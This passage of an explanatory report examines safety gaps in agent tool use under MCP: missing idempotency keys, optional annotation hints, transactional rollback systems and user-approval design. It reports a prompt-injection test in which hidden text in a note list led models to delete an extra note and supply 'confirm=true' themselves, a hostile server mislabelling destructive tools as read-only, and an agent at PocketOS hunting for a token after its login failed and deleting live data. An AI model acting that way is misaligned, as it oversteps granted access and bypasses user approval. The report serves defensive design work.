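MCP does not supply an idempotency key. Under the July 2026 revision, if a response stream breaks, the request is lost and the client has to send it again under a new ID (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2026). The hotel therefore cannot use that ID to recognise a repeat. It can add a parameter for an idempotency key to its own tool, but every agent then has to learn how that particular tool works.

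An optional extension of the protocol lets a server return a handle for a long-running task, which the agent can use to ask how the task ended. This helps if the connection breaks later, but the reply that contains the handle can get lost too. If a tool lists the traveller's reservations, the agent can check it before trying again, although a slow first request might still go through just after the check.

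### Four hints and their defaults

The MCP specification has four optional hints, which it calls annotations. The table gives their definitions and defaults from Model Context Protocol (2025) and applies them to the hotel's reservation tool.

| Hint | Meaning if true | Default | Reservation tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool does not change its environment | False | False |
| `destructiveHint` | Its changes may be destructive, not just additions | True | False |
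| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no further effect | False | False, or true with an idempotency key |
| `openWorldHint` | It may deal with an open-ended set of outside parties | True | Depends on the hotel's system |

The first hint makes much the same distinction that McIlraith, Son and Zeng made in 2001 between information-providing and world-altering services. The second and third matter only for tools that are not read-only.

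An application can use the hints to decide when to ask the user for approval, and might run read-only tools without asking. A hostile server could then mark a tool that deletes files as read-only, and the application would run it without giving the user a chance to refuse. Under the specification, clients should therefore not rely on hints from untrusted servers. When the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol first discussed the idea, contributor Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, even the tool's display title. The maintainers advise anyone who needs a guarantee to use network controls or a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach.

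Even accurate hints are also limited, because they describe a tool rather than a particular call. A correct `destructiveHint` on a tool for deleting volumes would have been the same whether the call deleted PocketOS's test data or its live data.

Estimates of how many tools have hints vary widely. In July 2026, Trofimov and Novikov collected the definitions of 98,291 tools from remote servers in the official registry. About 74% had at least one hint, but a single publisher supplied 45% of the tools and filled in all four hints on every one. Of the remaining tools, 53% had at least one hint.

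For *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, Afsar (2026) drew 400 servers at random from those that users install on their own computers through npm, a package manager. Only 195 started, and about 41% of their 2,766 tools had hints, compared with 58.5% in a hand-picked set of 24 servers. Samples of well-known servers therefore probably overstate how common hints are. Developers seem to decide once per server whether to add hints, since 72 servers had them on every tool and 122 had them on none. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) reports an even lower share, 325 of 1,856 tools (17.5%).

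These surveys counted hints without checking whether they were accurate. Yao and colleagues found that some destructive tools carry a hint that they are harmless. Even accurate hints do little to help an agent recover, because they don't include how to cancel a booking, by when, or at what cost.

### Transactions for agents

Several research groups are trying to give agents something like a database transaction. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) defines it as a limited series of steps by an agent that takes effect only if the result meets the conditions of the task. Otherwise, the software rolls the steps back or compensates for them. But only 27 of the 435 works on long-running agents that *Always-On Agents* (2026) surveyed offered any way to roll back.

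*Cordon* (2026) describes a system that makes reversible changes to local data immediately but delays the agent's effects on the outside world until it has checked the whole task.

In an example from Trofimov and Novikov, an agent with a budget of 1,500 euros books a flight for 900 euros and a hotel for 700 euros at the same time. Each booking fits the budget, but together they exceed it by 100 euros. The agent cancels the hotel, but the flight is non-refundable. If the agent had collected both prices before booking, the software could have rejected the trip without the traveller paying anything.

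Holding back calls does not work for every task. An agent cannot receive a confirmation number for a flight it has not bought, so any step that needs the number has to wait. A negotiating agent cannot learn how the other side will respond without making an offer.

*Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) instead models a system that makes outside calls one at a time. If the task fails, the system compensates for them in reverse order, as BPEL did. This prevents calls from finishing out of order, but the agent can no longer save time by contacting the airline and the hotel at once.

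Trofimov and Novikov compared what several systems aim to cover. Their comparison rests on the systems' stated designs rather than on tests.

| System | Method | Some of the gaps |
|---|---|---|
| RAC | Compensates for earlier calls after a failure | Does not prevent duplicates or hold back effects |
| Cordon | Holds outside effects until the task passes its checks | Needs idempotent tools to prevent duplicates |
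| Atomix | Holds effects and tracks which steps depend on provisional ones | Cannot release several irreversible effects as a unit |
| CoAgent | Reorders conflicting calls by different agents and uses registered reverse operations | Covers only some conflicts |

All of these systems need facts about each tool, such as which call reverses another. MCP has no standard place for these facts, so the systems' developers must supply them, much as BPEL engineers wrote handlers.

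The gap in Atomix affects the Vienna trip because the software has to send one purchase before the other, even after approving both. If the airline accepts and the hotel then refuses, the traveller still has to pay a cancellation fee. To guarantee that both bookings succeed or neither does, the airline and the hotel would both have to promise to complete their bookings before either booking is completed.

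Temporary holds come close to this. The agent could hold a seat and a room for 20 minutes, check the total price and then confirm both. In the earlier planning example, an airline's undeclared seat hold left the traveller with a room but no flight. The same hold would be useful if the airline declared it, along with its quote number and time limit. One confirmation could still fail or arrive too late, but that is less likely than the hotel refusing a booking because it has no rooms left.

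A dry run, which reports what a call would do without doing it, also depends on the provider. If Railway had offered a dry run and the agent had used it, it could have shown that the volume at PocketOS held live data. Some MCP tools have a dry-run setting that is on by default, but the model can usually switch it off.

### Who asks the user

The MCP specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call. The application that runs the agent can ask for approval, or the server can send a question for the application to pass on. Yao and colleagues found that each side often relies on the other to ask. For example, the developers of a server for mapping software turned off its confirmation step by default because they expected applications to ask.

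An estimated 90% of destructive tools have no confirmation step on the server (95% confidence interval 82–95%). Of 41 open-source applications and software kits, 32 ask for no approval by default. Of 168 destructive tools whose servers ask the user for confirmation by default, 130 can still run if the application cannot pass the question on, and most of these accept a confirmation from the model instead.

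A confirmation that the model itself can supply is a weak safeguard. In one test, a user asked an agent to delete an old note, and the list of notes contained a hidden instruction to delete another. Four of five inexpensive models carried out the extra deletion in 479 of 960 runs, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash never did. Some of the runs used a tool that deleted notes only if the call included `confirm=true`. Even when the hidden text did not mention this setting, the models supplied it in 127 of 169 attempts.

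Yao and colleagues then paired their sample of tools with 25 of the applications and calculated what would happen under different rules.

| Rule | Destructive tools that run without approval | Destructive tools that refuse to run | Harmless tools that need approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current defaults | 60.7% | 0.7% | 32.5% |
| Applications pass on every question from a server | 56.7% | 0% | 35.2% |
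| Applications ask unless a hint marks the tool as safe | 5.4% | 0.7% | 82.6% |
| Destructive tools refuse to run if they cannot ask | 0% | 71.0% | 32.5% |

The percentages are shares of tool-application pairs, so they do not measure how often people encounter the problem. Adding seven popular closed-source applications, including Claude Code and Cursor, lowers the first figure from 60.7% to 47.5%. The "harmless" tools are those that an automatic scan flagged as possibly destructive but a closer reading cleared.

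The third rule works far better than the second because few tools ask questions. But it would make people approve many more harmless calls, so they may stop paying attention.

### Approval fatigue

Small studies suggest that many people already approve prompts without reading them carefully. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three of 16 participants read approval prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to make them go away. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also described clicking through familiar prompts and becoming less careful over time.

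In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), problems with user review played a part in 105 of 290 reports about agents and people's files. In 80 of those 105, the agent had permission to act without asking, which some users had given it to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt did not show what the action would do. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but the script can contain any code. A prompt also cannot show side effects that the provider left out of a tool's description, a common kind of mismatch in the survey by Shi and colleagues.

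One alternative is to let a second language model approve the calls. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) criticizes commercial agents for often making users choose between constant permission prompts and such a reviewer, over which they may have little control. Another alternative is a sandbox in which the agent can act freely. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic reports that sandboxing reduced the number of permission prompts in Claude Code by 84%. A sandbox can protect the files on a computer, but an agent has to act outside it to make a booking.

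Narrower permissions may suit bookings better. *Options, Not Clicks* tested ConLeash, a system in which "Always Allow" covers only calls within a stated boundary, such as emails to addresses at one company. Participants granted lasting permission 3.5 times as often as with ordinary prompts. A traveller could allow refundable bookings up to 300 euros and approve anything else by hand. The limit would have to apply to every way the agent could make a booking, because agents often try another way when a user refuses a request. At PocketOS, the agent searched for a token when its own login details did not work.

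*Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that prompts show whether the user can reverse an action. A prompt such as "Buy seat for €180, cancel by Friday for €60" lets a traveller consider the cancellation terms before deciding whether to buy. To write it, the application would have to find the fee and the deadline in the airline's text, which may not include them.
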